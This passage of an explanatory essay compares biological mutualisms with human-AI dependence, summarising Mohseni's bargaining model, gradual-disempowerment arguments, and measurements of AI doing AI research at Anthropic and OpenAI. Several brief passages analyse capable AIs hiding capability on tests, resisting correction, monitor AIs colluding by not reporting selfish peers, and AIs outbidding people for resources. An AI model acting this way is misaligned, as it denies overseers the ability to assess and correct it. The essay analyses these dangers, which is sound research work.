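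The order of events is only partly known in all these cases. In Kenya, the researchers removed the large herbivores first, so the trees' need for ants clearly fell before the ants changed. But they compared rewards and ants after ten years of fencing, so they inferred from the ants' diets and nests that the loss of rewards caused the change. For the plants, the evolutionary trees are consistent with either order. Some lineages may have gained an alternative and then lost the fungi, while others may have lost the fungi first and survived because an alternative evolved soon afterwards. For *Monocercomonoides*, the evolutionary tree suggests that the replacement came before the loss, but this is also inferred from living relatives.

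The *E. coli* experiment by Melero-Jiménez and colleagues, in which one strain became independent and outlived its partner, comes closer to a direct observation.

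## A bargaining model of AI that stops needing people

Researchers could set how much each partner needed the other in the plant model and the yeast cultures, but nobody can do this with people and AI systems. Claims about what would happen if AI stopped needing people are therefore based on economic reasoning, comparisons with history, and a mathematical model that uses the biologists' definition of mutualism.

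### Why the partnership might last

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) distinguishes AI that automates what people already do from AI that helps them do new things. With the second kind, people remain "indispensable for value creation" and keep their bargaining power, both over wages and in politics. He doesn't expect this to happen by itself, because he thinks engineers, businesses and governments all have too much incentive to automate. People who were no longer needed for production would be in a weak position to stop others from cutting their income.

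In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at every task. His argument uses comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do the work for which it gives up the least. Suppose a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value by doing a doctor's work for an hour, or $2,000 by doing an electrical engineer's. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the human should see the patient.

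This works only if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Smith thinks computing power could be such a limit, but energy could not, because people need it too. If the owners of AI can turn more energy into more computing power, they might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. When he reposted the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026, he said it was in effect an argument for laws that stop data centres from using too much land and energy.

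Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a decent wage either. Even if the human doctor's hour were worth $2 instead of $200, the human should still see the patient. Two replies to arguments of this kind, *On comparative advantage and AGI* and *Why I'm worried about job loss*, note that people could keep a comparative advantage in something while many lost their jobs or earned very little.

Others would rely on law to protect people. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to retiring abroad. A retiree has few skills to sell and doesn't need the locals to share her values, but she needs them to respect her property. Hanson expects people to live comfortably on what they own if the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people.

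In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations can. People and AIs could then make many small trades over a long period, and Salib and Goldstein argue that the gains from these trades would far exceed the gains from conflict.

### Institutions that rely on people's work

If people benefit from being needed, they may lose those benefits when the need disappears. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also rely on people's work and thinking, so until now any system that failed to meet basic human needs has eventually collapsed.

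In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach people, and they would lose influence as consumers as well as workers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. This would happen even if no AI system seized power, as long as companies and governments replaced people because their rivals were doing so.

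In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay wealthy but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the more severe one, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Only the severe outcome clearly leaves people worse off than before AI, unless the loss of influence also counts as a harm.

*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series (Drago and Laine, 2025), makes a similar argument, comparing the people and organisations that control AI to the governments of rentier states. These governments get their income from oil or minerals instead of taxes on their citizens' work, so they earn little by building schools, and many neglect their citizens.

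But rentier states differ greatly. Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income, slightly above $8,000 per person. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute generous welfare in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to credible threats of revolt. Norway, which had a stable democracy before it found oil, shared its oil income widely.

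Citizens can do well under a government that hardly needs their work if they can threaten it or already control it. Drago and Laine doubt that a revolt could threaten a state with AI surveillance and autonomous drones. They think democratic institutions are probably necessary to protect people, but that institutional solutions alone would not be stable, so they also want technology that keeps people economically useful.

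### The parts of the model

The preprint *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this dispute as bargaining between people and AI over one unit of resources. The AI's preferences are the goals it reliably acts as if it had, so the model assumes nothing about its inner life.

people's payoff = 1 − e^(−sx)

AI's payoff = (1 − α) × AI's own output + α × people's payoff

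- x is the share of resources that people get. The AI gets the rest.
- s is how productive resources are in people's hands. It was 1 before AI.
- α is the AI's alignment, the weight it gives to people's payoff. At 0 it is indifferent to people, and at 1 it cares about nothing else.
- κ is the AI's capability, the output towards its own goal that it gets from each unit of resources. With share 1 − x, its output is κ(1 − x), as long as people get enough to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going.
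- θ is the AI's independence. If people get less than that, the AI's output falls to a fraction θ of what it would otherwise be.

(The α here has nothing to do with the α of the plant model, and neither does the γ below.)

The AI's need for people is therefore 1 − θ, the fraction of its output it would lose without them. At θ = 0.3 it would lose 70%, and at θ = 1 it would lose nothing.

Before AI, people have all the resources and a payoff of 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63, which is their no-interaction baseline. If AI makes resources s times as productive in people's hands, they need only a share x_h to be as well off as before. With this payoff formula, x_h is 1/s, so if s is 4, x_h is 0.25.

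### What exchange can secure

Suppose the AI is indifferent to people (α = 0). Without them it would produce θκ from all the resources. If it gives them a share x and they keep working, it produces κ(1 − x). It gains from the exchange only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so it will give people at most 1 − θ of the resources. Since people need at least x_h, both sides can be better off only if

x_h < 1 − θ

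When x_h is 0.25, θ must be below 0.75. (If the share that keeps people working is larger than x_h, it replaces x_h in this condition.) At θ = 0.6, the AI could give people up to 40% of the resources and still gain. At θ = 0.8, it could give only 20%, which is too little to restore their baseline.

The plant model has the same limit. If a plant could gather 90% of the phosphorus it needed on its own, it gained from its fungus only if it gave away less than 10% of its carbon.

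Capability κ doesn't appear in the condition because it multiplies the AI's output equally with and without people. A far more capable AI could therefore remain a good partner if it still depended on people, while a less capable AI that had become independent could not.

People may also have leverage because they can do damage. Mohseni uses γ for the loss that people could impose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce. The AI will then give up to 1 − θ + γ. If it no longer needs people at all, γ has to be greater than x_h. For example, if people could always destroy 30 units of output, γ would be 0.3 for an AI that can produce 100 units, which is enough when x_h is 0.25. For an AI that can produce 1,000 units, γ would be only 0.03.

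A relationship that rests only on this threat is not a mutualism, even if people benefit from it, because the AI would be better off if people did not exist. The welfare payments that Eibl and Hertog attribute to fear of revolt are similar, because the rulers hardly needed the recipients' work.

### Why a bargain can leave people below their baseline

Even when both sides could gain, the agreement they reach may leave people worse off than before AI. Mohseni predicts the agreement with a standard formula from bargaining theory, the asymmetric Nash solution. It picks the division that maximises

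(people's gain)^(1 − p) × (AI's gain)^p

where p, between 0 and 1, is the AI's bargaining power. This includes advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position. Each side's gain is measured from its disagreement point, which is what it would get if bargaining failed.

People's disagreement point can be lower than their baseline, because they cannot return to the world before AI. If talks fail, they might lose a conflict, or lose land and energy to an AI that outbids them. Mohseni uses δ for the fraction of their baseline that they would lose. If δ is 0.5, an agreement that leaves people with 60% of their baseline counts as a gain, and it would be rational for them to accept it.

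In this model, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power can offer people little even when it depends on them completely. Suppose that the AI cannot produce anything without people (θ = 0), that s is 4 and δ is 0.5, and that people need 5% of resources to keep working. The AI would then offer them only about 9.5% of the resources, which gives them half their former payoff. They could ruin the AI by refusing, but they would do no better themselves. These figures are calculated from the model for an extreme case, and people with more bargaining power would get more.

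Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameters to find out how often this matters. In 62.3% of them, some division would have left both sides above their baselines without any alignment, but the predicted agreement did so in only 36.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities. The gap between them still shows that dependence and bargaining power are separate questions.

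For people and AI, as for hosts and symbionts, losing a partner is different from never having had one. Mohseni's baseline is the world before AI, but a bargain depends on what people would have if the relationship broke down now. If people had come to rely on AI, a breakdown might leave them much worse off than they were before AI, even without a conflict.

### Suppliers that the AI can replace

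The AI may need an input without needing any particular supplier of it. Suppose two identical groups of people can each supply the chips an AI needs. Each group had a payoff of 10 before AI and would have 6 without a deal. If one group asks for a payoff of 9, the other can ask for 8 and win the deal. They keep undercutting each other until they are asking for only 6. Both groups end up with less than the 10 they had before AI, however much the AI needs chips.

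Competition among AIs for people's cooperation can instead raise people's share, but only up to 1 − θ. When θ is 0.9, that is a tenth of the resources.

A group that controls an input nobody else can supply is in a much better position. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, an elite of 5% of the population controls computing and stays above its baseline without any alignment until θ passes 0.92. The rest of the population needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above its own baseline when θ is only 0.5. This resembles Drago and Laine's concern about who would control AI, but much of the gap comes from Mohseni's assumptions that the rest have less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. If they had the elite's values for both, they would need no alignment at θ = 0.5.

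### How much alignment would have to take the place of need

At θ = 1 and γ = 0, people add nothing to the AI's output and cannot threaten it. It will leave them enough only if it cares about them. Mohseni proves that the alignment required is then at least

κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63)

whichever bargaining formula one uses. Leaving people the share x_h costs the AI κx_h of its own output and gives people a payoff of 0.63, so the more capable the AI, the more it gives up. He also derives the exact requirement when the AI has all the bargaining power. These are the values for x_h = 0.25, calculated from his formulas:

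| Capability (κ) | Minimum alignment under any bargain | Alignment required if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The individual numbers mean little, because α depends on the units used to measure the two payoffs. If people's payoff were measured in units one-hundredth the size, the minimum in the last row would fall from 0.98 to 0.28. But for any fixed choice of units, the minimum approaches 1 as κx_h grows.

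Alignment also has to survive selection among AI systems. Suppose one AI variant leaves people a quarter of its resources and a selfish variant leaves them nothing. If variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep, the selfish one takes over unless sanctions, such as retirement by developers or loss of customers, take at least a quarter of its resources on average. A monitor that catches 40% of selfish variants and takes half their resources imposes an average loss of only 20%, which is too little. Catching 60% would be enough. But if the monitors are AIs from the same population and selfish ones don't report each other, they catch a smaller share as selfish variants spread, and the sanctions become too weak once selfish variants exceed about 17% of the population. As with rhizobia, a helpful type can become less common when sanctions weaken, although AI developers can deliberately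 choose which variants to copy.

### Bargaining while need is falling

The plant and yeast studies compared partnerships at fixed levels of need. Mohseni also considers two periods, and the AI becomes more capable and independent between them. People can halt this change after the first period and keep the terms they have. If they let it continue, they have to accept whatever a stronger AI agrees to later.

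Both sides might do better if the change went ahead and people received a fair share of the result. But the AI cannot credibly promise that share if it will be strong enough to break the promise, so people may halt the change. An enforceable commitment would solve the problem, and Mohseni argues for making one while people still have leverage.

More alignment can make these wasteful halts more common. In his numerical example, people make such a halt in 65% of the later situations he tested if α is 0, and in 86% if α is 0.8, because the better-aligned AI treats them so well in the first period that they have more to lose. The wasteful halts disappear only when α passes about 0.995.

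People also need to know when to halt. If they would stop any AI they knew was highly capable, every highly capable AI has a reason to do badly in tests, whether or not it is aligned. Mohseni shows that highly capable AIs will all hide their capability if they are not too common and if hiding loses them little and is hard to detect. Doing badly on purpose would then not be evidence of bad intentions.

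### An AI that leaves people alone

An AI that needs people may have a reason to coerce them, so it might become less dangerous if it stops needing them. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AI systems legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals openly and have less incentive to deceive people. Mohseni also credits Barnett with the argument that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them.

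Mohseni accepts that an AI might get what it wants without taking anything people have, in which case δ is 0 and people keep their baseline. The mutualism would still have ended, but without harm, much as a plant lineage can give up its fungi and live by other means. But Mohseni argues that an AI with open-ended goals would want the same land, energy and materials that people use. It could get them by outbidding people, without attacking anyone. Noah Smith made the same exception for energy.

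The model is not well suited to settling this disagreement between Barnett and Mohseni, which is really about whether an independent AI would be able and inclined to take what people already have. The model has a single pool of resources, and when γ is 0, the AI has the whole pool if bargaining fails. If people instead held a quarter of the pool that the AI could not or did not take, the AI could leave them that quarter and be no worse off than with no deal. Setting γ to 0.25 represents this case, but most of the results assume that γ is 0.

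### Growth and limited goals

AI might make the economy so productive that people would need only a tiny part of it. In the model, raising s from 4 to 40 lowers x_h from 0.25 to 0.025, and exchange can then work until θ reaches 0.975. Raising s also lowers the minimum alignment required, but if κ rises tenfold too, κx_h and the minimum stay the same. If s reaches 1,000 while κ is 10, the minimum is below 0.02, so an AI that cared about people only slightly might leave them enough.

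Growth does not help people if the AI does not care about them at all. At θ = 1 and γ = 0, the AI loses something by leaving them even a thousandth of the resources, and in the model even the smallest loss matters. Mohseni also doubts that x_h can keep shrinking, because there is a limit to how far technology can reduce the land, food and energy that people need.

The claim that alignment must become nearly perfect depends on what he calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as capability rises, the value the AI places on an extra unit of resources grows without limit compared with the value people place on it. In the parameter search, 41.9% of combinations required an alignment between 0.9 and 0.9999 when the value of the AI's goals grew with capability, and none required 0.9 or more when it did not.

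If people want to be able to correct the AI as well as to consume, alignment may still be necessary even when the AI's goal is limited. An AI has a reason to resist correction that would stop it from achieving its goal, and that reason is stronger when correction is more effective. Suppose people give control and consumption equal weight, and the AI would fully achieve its goal if nobody corrected it. When the AI has all the bargaining power, its alignment must be at least 0.5 if full control corrects it half the time, and at least 0.67 if full control always corrects it. Unlike the earlier requirement, this one does not rise with capability. It assumes that no amount of extra consumption could make up for losing all control, which not everyone would accept.

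### Binding law

Salib and Goldstein's proposal relies on continuing trade, so it works best while AI systems still gain something from people. They exclude the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans" (quoted in Mohseni). In Mohseni's model, the gains from trade disappear as θ approaches 1. After that, legal rights protect people only if the AI faces a large enough penalty for breaking the law. When x_h is 0.25, the penalty has to exceed a quarter of the AI's possible output.

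Hanson's proposal is harder to dismiss. If AI systems rely on property law to keep the peace among themselves, robbing people might put their own arrangements at risk. What they stand to lose would grow with the AI economy, so it need not become small relative to what the AI can produce. A model with one AI cannot represent this. Mohseni replies that enforcement would come either from other AIs, in which case it matters whether they care about people, or from a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. But AIs might enforce the law only to protect their own property. Whether that would also protect people depends on whether the AIs could deny them the law's protection without weakening it for everyone else.

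### Working horses

Some very unequal partnerships in biology last, such as those between cells and their mitochondria or between people and domesticated animals. Mohseni thinks they last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. When the need ends, the weaker partner may disappear, as the mitochondrion did in *Monocercomonoides*. His historical example is the horse. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

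Horses are a warning against relying on comparative advantage. Smith points out that they were replaced even though they still had a comparative advantage in pulling things. Their food was becoming cheaper, but stables took up urban land and horses took time to look after, and people had found better uses for that land and time.

The comparison fits Mohseni's own model badly in some ways. People stopped needing horses because of tractors, which were not a party to any bargain. That is closer to Drago and Laine's scenario, in which the owners of AI stop needing workers. Horses also had no property, legal rights or votes, and could not stop people from building tractors. People have such powers now, though the argument is partly about whether they would keep them.

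The fall in numbers also doesn't show that horses ended up below their no-interaction baseline. People had bred working horses in large numbers because they needed them, so much of the fall may have undone an earlier increase. A fair test would compare how many horses there are today, and how well they live, with what would have happened if people had never domesticated them. The human population grew without AI, so a similar fall would be a loss from a level that people had reached on their own.

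### What Mohseni proves and what he assumes

The limit on exchange and the minimum alignment at θ = 1 follow mathematically from the model's payoffs and its definition of mutualism alone. The results about what people would actually receive also depend on the Nash formula. Mohseni says that using the formula here is a modelling choice, because the AI's output jumps when people get enough to keep working, which breaks one of the formula's usual conditions. As a check, he tried two other standard ways of dividing gains. Where θ was above 0.8, the median alignment required was between 0.96 and 0.98 under all three.

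He assumes, but does not prove, that as AI becomes more capable

- it becomes more independent of people,
- people can impose smaller losses on it relative to its output,
- it gains bargaining power, and
- people have more to lose if bargaining fails.

The first assumption matters most, because exchange can protect people at any level of capability if θ stays low. Mohseni gives two developments that would end AI's dependence: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. He acknowledges that the dependence might not end if new tasks for people keep appearing. Several accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, similarly assume uninterrupted progress in AI, according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026).

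Even if AI's independence from people eventually rises with its capability, it may not rise steadily. By the law of the minimum, an AI that could do everything except one essential task would still depend on people for its whole output. In a model by Korinek and Suh, which Smith summarises on Noahpinion, people's work strongly complements machines until machines take over the last task, then suddenly becomes a poor substitute for them. Independence could therefore stay low through years of rapid progress and then jump. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI uses still requires people, separately from how capable AI is.

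## What AI developers and systems still need from people

Mohseni advises tracking AI's dependence on people. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, lists what AI systems need from people and institutions: data, energy, maintenance, evaluation, legal permission, social legitimacy, places to operate and limited roles to fill. In return, people get help with tasks such as prediction, search and coordination. Chakraborty takes from ecology the idea that a partnership is more likely to last when both sides gain, neither can shift all its burdens onto the other indefinitely, and sanctions and exit are possible. The paper doesn't treat AI as literally another species.

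This is a theoretical proposal, supported by a literature review, equations and simulations. It does not measure how much AI depends on any item in the list, or how easily something else could replace it. Those questions have different answers for different inputs:

- **Research and engineering work.** People choose research questions, write and check code, run experiments and decide which results to trust. AI systems already do part of this work.
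- **Written material and feedback.** Developers train models on text that people have written and on people's judgements of the models' answers. Material that models generate can replace some of it.
- **Chips and power.** People design and make chips, build data centres and run power stations. Replacing them would take robots as well as software.
- **Customers.** Sales and investment pay for everything else.
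- **Legal permission.** Governments can allow, restrict or forbid the training and use of a model.

A trained model needs less from people than its developer does. It can keep answering questions without new writing or research as long as it has working chips and power, but the developer needs both new writing and research to build a better model. A sudden loss of researchers would therefore stop progress long before it stopped the models already in use.

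### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures on its own research in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They use a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions and the results for August:

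| Level | What it means | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | AI works without a person in the loop | None of the work measured |
| AL4 | AI "leads": it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3 | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL0–AL2 | Less AI involvement, or none | Less than 10% |

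The last two shares follow from Anthropic's statement that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4. In February, less than 1% of the work was at AL4. Anthropic made the estimates itself, from Slack messages and other internal records.

People still set the tasks and supervise the work in the 26% of research that Claude leads at AL4. If every researcher left, that work would also stop, or at least go unsupervised. The share that Claude leads could rise a long way before Anthropic's research became independent of people.

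Some supervision takes little human time, however. About 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August. An automatic monitor checked each action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and people received only about 50 of the highest-priority cases.

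OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people.

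OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The measure counts any intervention, whether it rescued the task or saved a few minutes, so it doesn't show how many tasks would have failed without help. The results also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may be the ones where human judgement matters most.

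High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. According to OpenAI, people still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) suggests why people still make these judgements. Agents worked on questions from two unpublished research projects and did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and the original authors may have had firm views about how to answer their own questions. Agents have done much better at reproducing finished research, where somebody has already chosen the question and found an answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and tries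 to obtain the same results. Success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the test's ceiling fifteen months later.

### What faster progress shows about need

The most recent outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. By Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's broader estimate is that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

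METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI and stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If the earlier pace was 1 and the current pace is 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9. If its researchers had to work without AI, Anthropic's pace would fall to about 1.2, a drop of more than a third.

That measures how much the researchers need AI. Measuring how much AI development needs people would require comparing the current pace with the pace AI could keep up without researchers, and METR's figures don't include that comparison. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. People mostly used AI as a research assistant, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

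Employees' estimates were much higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report, finding that it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed it.

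A large gain for one person can become a small gain for a company when some steps stay slow. Suppose a change to a program takes eight hours to write and two to review. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, the change takes three hours instead of ten. Even if writing took no time, the two hours of review would remain, so the work could go at most five times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, and it resembles the law of the minimum. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic by June.

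Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers by revealing confidential details. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate real progress, and the period before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both companies also have a commercial interest in appearing to make fast progress, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

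*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that depend less on what employees think, including how researchers spend their time and the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, instead of labour. If AI replaced researchers, the capital share should rise. But it would also rise if chips became more expensive while the same people did the same work, so the capital share would be better evidence if combined with records of what the researchers were doing.

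### Which people are needed

Research may still need people, but fewer of them or different ones. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped offering the sessions. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, and the questions apparently did not move to another channel run by people.

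AI may replace junior researchers before senior ones. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks (*Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*). That is one person's opinion of his employer's product, but it shows how a company can need fewer junior researchers to do routine work while still depending on senior ones to direct research. If its future research directors would have come from those junior roles, it may later have too few.

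### Chips, customers and permission

As AI does more of the research, other inputs can become scarcer, much as phosphorus can when a farmer adds only nitrogen. OpenAI expects that computing power may limit progress more as other bottlenecks ease. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, but the research may still have needed all the compute it used.

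The computing power behind notable AI models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and almost all of it relies on chips from a single foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The people who run that foundry have more leverage than most other suppliers because they are much harder to replace. But their leverage doesn't necessarily protect anyone else, as in Mohseni's example of an elite that controls computing.

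Developers need customers because chips and power cost money. Investors can pay for a while, and the industry has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on computing infrastructure, but investors eventually expect sales. A developer can also benefit from a model without selling access to it, by using it in its own research, but this doesn't by itself bring in money to pay for chips and power.

Unlike the other inputs, permission is not needed to run a model, so withholding it matters only if somebody enforces the decision. A restriction may also just move the work elsewhere. In August, OpenAI required researchers to use its Astra model only in more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power given to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but increased use of other models made up about 85% of the drop. This was a company's internal rule,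 but a law that covered only one model could have the same effect. Similarly, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, another would take the lead, so it proposes a verifiable system under which developers in several countries could slow down together.

### Websites and the companies that copy them

AI developers get written material from different suppliers on very different terms. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's account of the training data for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The data included public information from the internet up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, work by data-labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who had agreed to its use, and data that Anthropic generated itself. The contractors receive payment, and the users can decline. Anthropic collects public web pages with a crawler, a program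 that visits and copies them. Website owners do not have to agree first, but they can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, which Anthropic says its crawler follows.

Search engines have long copied websites too, but they send visitors in return. Their results are mainly links, which are useful only if some users follow them. An AI answer can contain the information itself, so it can be useful without a link.

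One measure of the exchange is the crawl-to-referral ratio, the number of pages a company copies from a site for each visitor it sends there. In an invented example, a search engine copies 10,000 pages and sends 1,000 visitors, a ratio of 10 to 1. An AI company copies the same number and sends 10 visitors, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. The site earns 2 cents per visitor and spends $1 serving the pages to each company. In the example, AI answers also halve the number of visitors who arrive through search.

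| Situation | Site's net income |
|---|---|
| Search engine only | $19.00 |
| AI answers exist and the AI company copies the site | $8.20 |
| AI answers exist and the site blocks the AI company | $9.00 |
| AI answers exist and the AI company pays the site $2 | $10.20 |

The AI company's crawler costs $1 and brings in 20 cents, so it accounts for only 80 cents of the loss. The other $10 comes from readers who no longer click through from search, and the AI company's ratio doesn't include that loss. To measure it, researchers would need to compare click rates for the same searches with and without an AI answer. Ratios also leave out visitors whose software doesn't reveal where they came from. Companies that sell tools to block or charge crawlers can count requests across many sites, but they benefit if the results alarm site owners.

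The table also shows why blocking may not restore a site's lost income. The site would earn $19 if AI answers did not exist (the no-interaction baseline). If it refuses to deal with the AI company, it earns $9 (its disagreement point), because readers can still get answers based on other sites. Accepting the $2 licence is better than blocking, but it leaves the site with little more than half its former income. A site could demand more if it had information nobody else has, but it is easy to replace if it reports the same facts as many others.

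Some publishers have signed licences with AI companies, some have sued, and some sites block crawlers or charge them for access. Blocking works as a sanction only if the crawler obeys the block or the site can recognise the crawler. When a company uses the same crawler for search and AI answers, a site that blocks it would also lose its visitors from that company's search engine.

The biological comparison only partly fits this case. The AI company still needs the writing and the site still needs visitors, but readers have less need to visit the site, so it loses visitors. In Kenya, by contrast, the acacias themselves needed their ants less and reduced the rewards they gave them. If a search engine starts to answer questions itself, the site has the same partner but gets less from it. If readers leave the search engine for a chatbot, a different partner has replaced it, and if the site blocks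 the crawler, the partnership has ended. None of these changes requires anything like evolution, because companies can redesign their products.

AI companies could be worse off later if websites stop publishing. In the plant model of Grasso and colleagues, plants benefited from being generous to their fungus because each kept the same one for life and gained when it grew. A website's writing can serve many AI companies, so a company that pays to keep the site going bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with its rivals.

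Question-and-answer sites could lose contributors as well as readers. Someone who gets a programming answer from an AI doesn't post the question, so nobody writes a public reply that could help train a later model. A drop in posts would not prove that AI was the cause, since the site might already have been losing users or have answered most of the common questions. A better test would compare the site with similar ones whose users had little access to AI.

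### Can models supply their own training material?

Synthetic data, meaning training material that models generate, reduces the need for human writing most clearly where a computer can check the result. For example, a model can write thousands of small programs, run them and keep the ones that work. It cannot learn about yesterday's election this way, because a person, or sometimes a sensor or camera, has to observe and record what happened.

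Training each new model on the previous model's output can also lose rare information. Suppose 1% of the pages a model writes describe an unusual disease, and a developer trains the next model only on 100 pages of that output. There is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of the pages mentions the disease, in which case the next model learns nothing about it. Larger samples make this less likely, and keeping the original human pages in the training material prevents it. Synthetic data can therefore make existing human writing more valuable, even as it reduces how much new writing a developer needs.

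METR saw no evidence that a shortage of data, algorithms or computing power would seriously slow Anthropic over the next 12 months, though its view changed several times during the assessment and it has little confidence in this conclusion. Developers could have enough data because synthetic material works well or because they have not yet exhausted what people have written. Only the first reason would mean they need human writers less.

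## When people need an AI service less, or can no longer do without it

People can also keep giving money, attention or personal data to an AI service that does little for them, much as citrus trees in rich soil keep feeding a fungus that slows their growth. The service harms them overall if they would do better in a world where it did not exist, which is the no-interaction baseline.

Suppose a firm pays $3,000 a month for an AI assistant. The assistant saves staff time worth $2,000, but checking its answers takes time worth $500, so the firm loses $1,500 a month. The loss ends if the firm can cancel and go back to working as before. The arrangement is parasitic only if the provider gains from it, and a provider that spends more than $3,000 a month serving the firm loses money too.

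The loss is harder to see when firms compete. Suppose two shops each pay $1,000 a month for an AI that writes advertisements. If only one shop used it, that shop would take $3,000 of sales a month from the other, but when both use it, neither gains sales and each is $1,000 worse off than if the AI did not exist. A shop that cancelled while the other kept using the AI would save $1,000 but lose $3,000 of sales, so both keep paying.

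If researchers took the AI away from one shop, they would find that the shop benefits from it. To detect the net cost, they would have to compare whole markets with and without the AI. For a service that mainly affects its own user, they could give it to a random half of a group who had never used it, then compare the two halves' work, spending, free time and wellbeing. Counting how often people use a service isn't enough to show that it benefits them, because people also use things they would be better off without.

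### Are smartphones parasites?

The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks made a biological argument of this kind about phones in *Smartphones: Parts of Our Minds? Or Parasites?* (2025), which they summarise in Open Forum's *The six-legged smart phone*. A parasite, by their definition, benefits from a close relationship that harms its host. They think phones began as mutualists that helped people stay in touch and find their way, but popular apps then came to serve their makers and advertisers more than their users. The companies profit from users' attention and data, while users lose sleep, have weaker offline relationships and suffer mood disorders.

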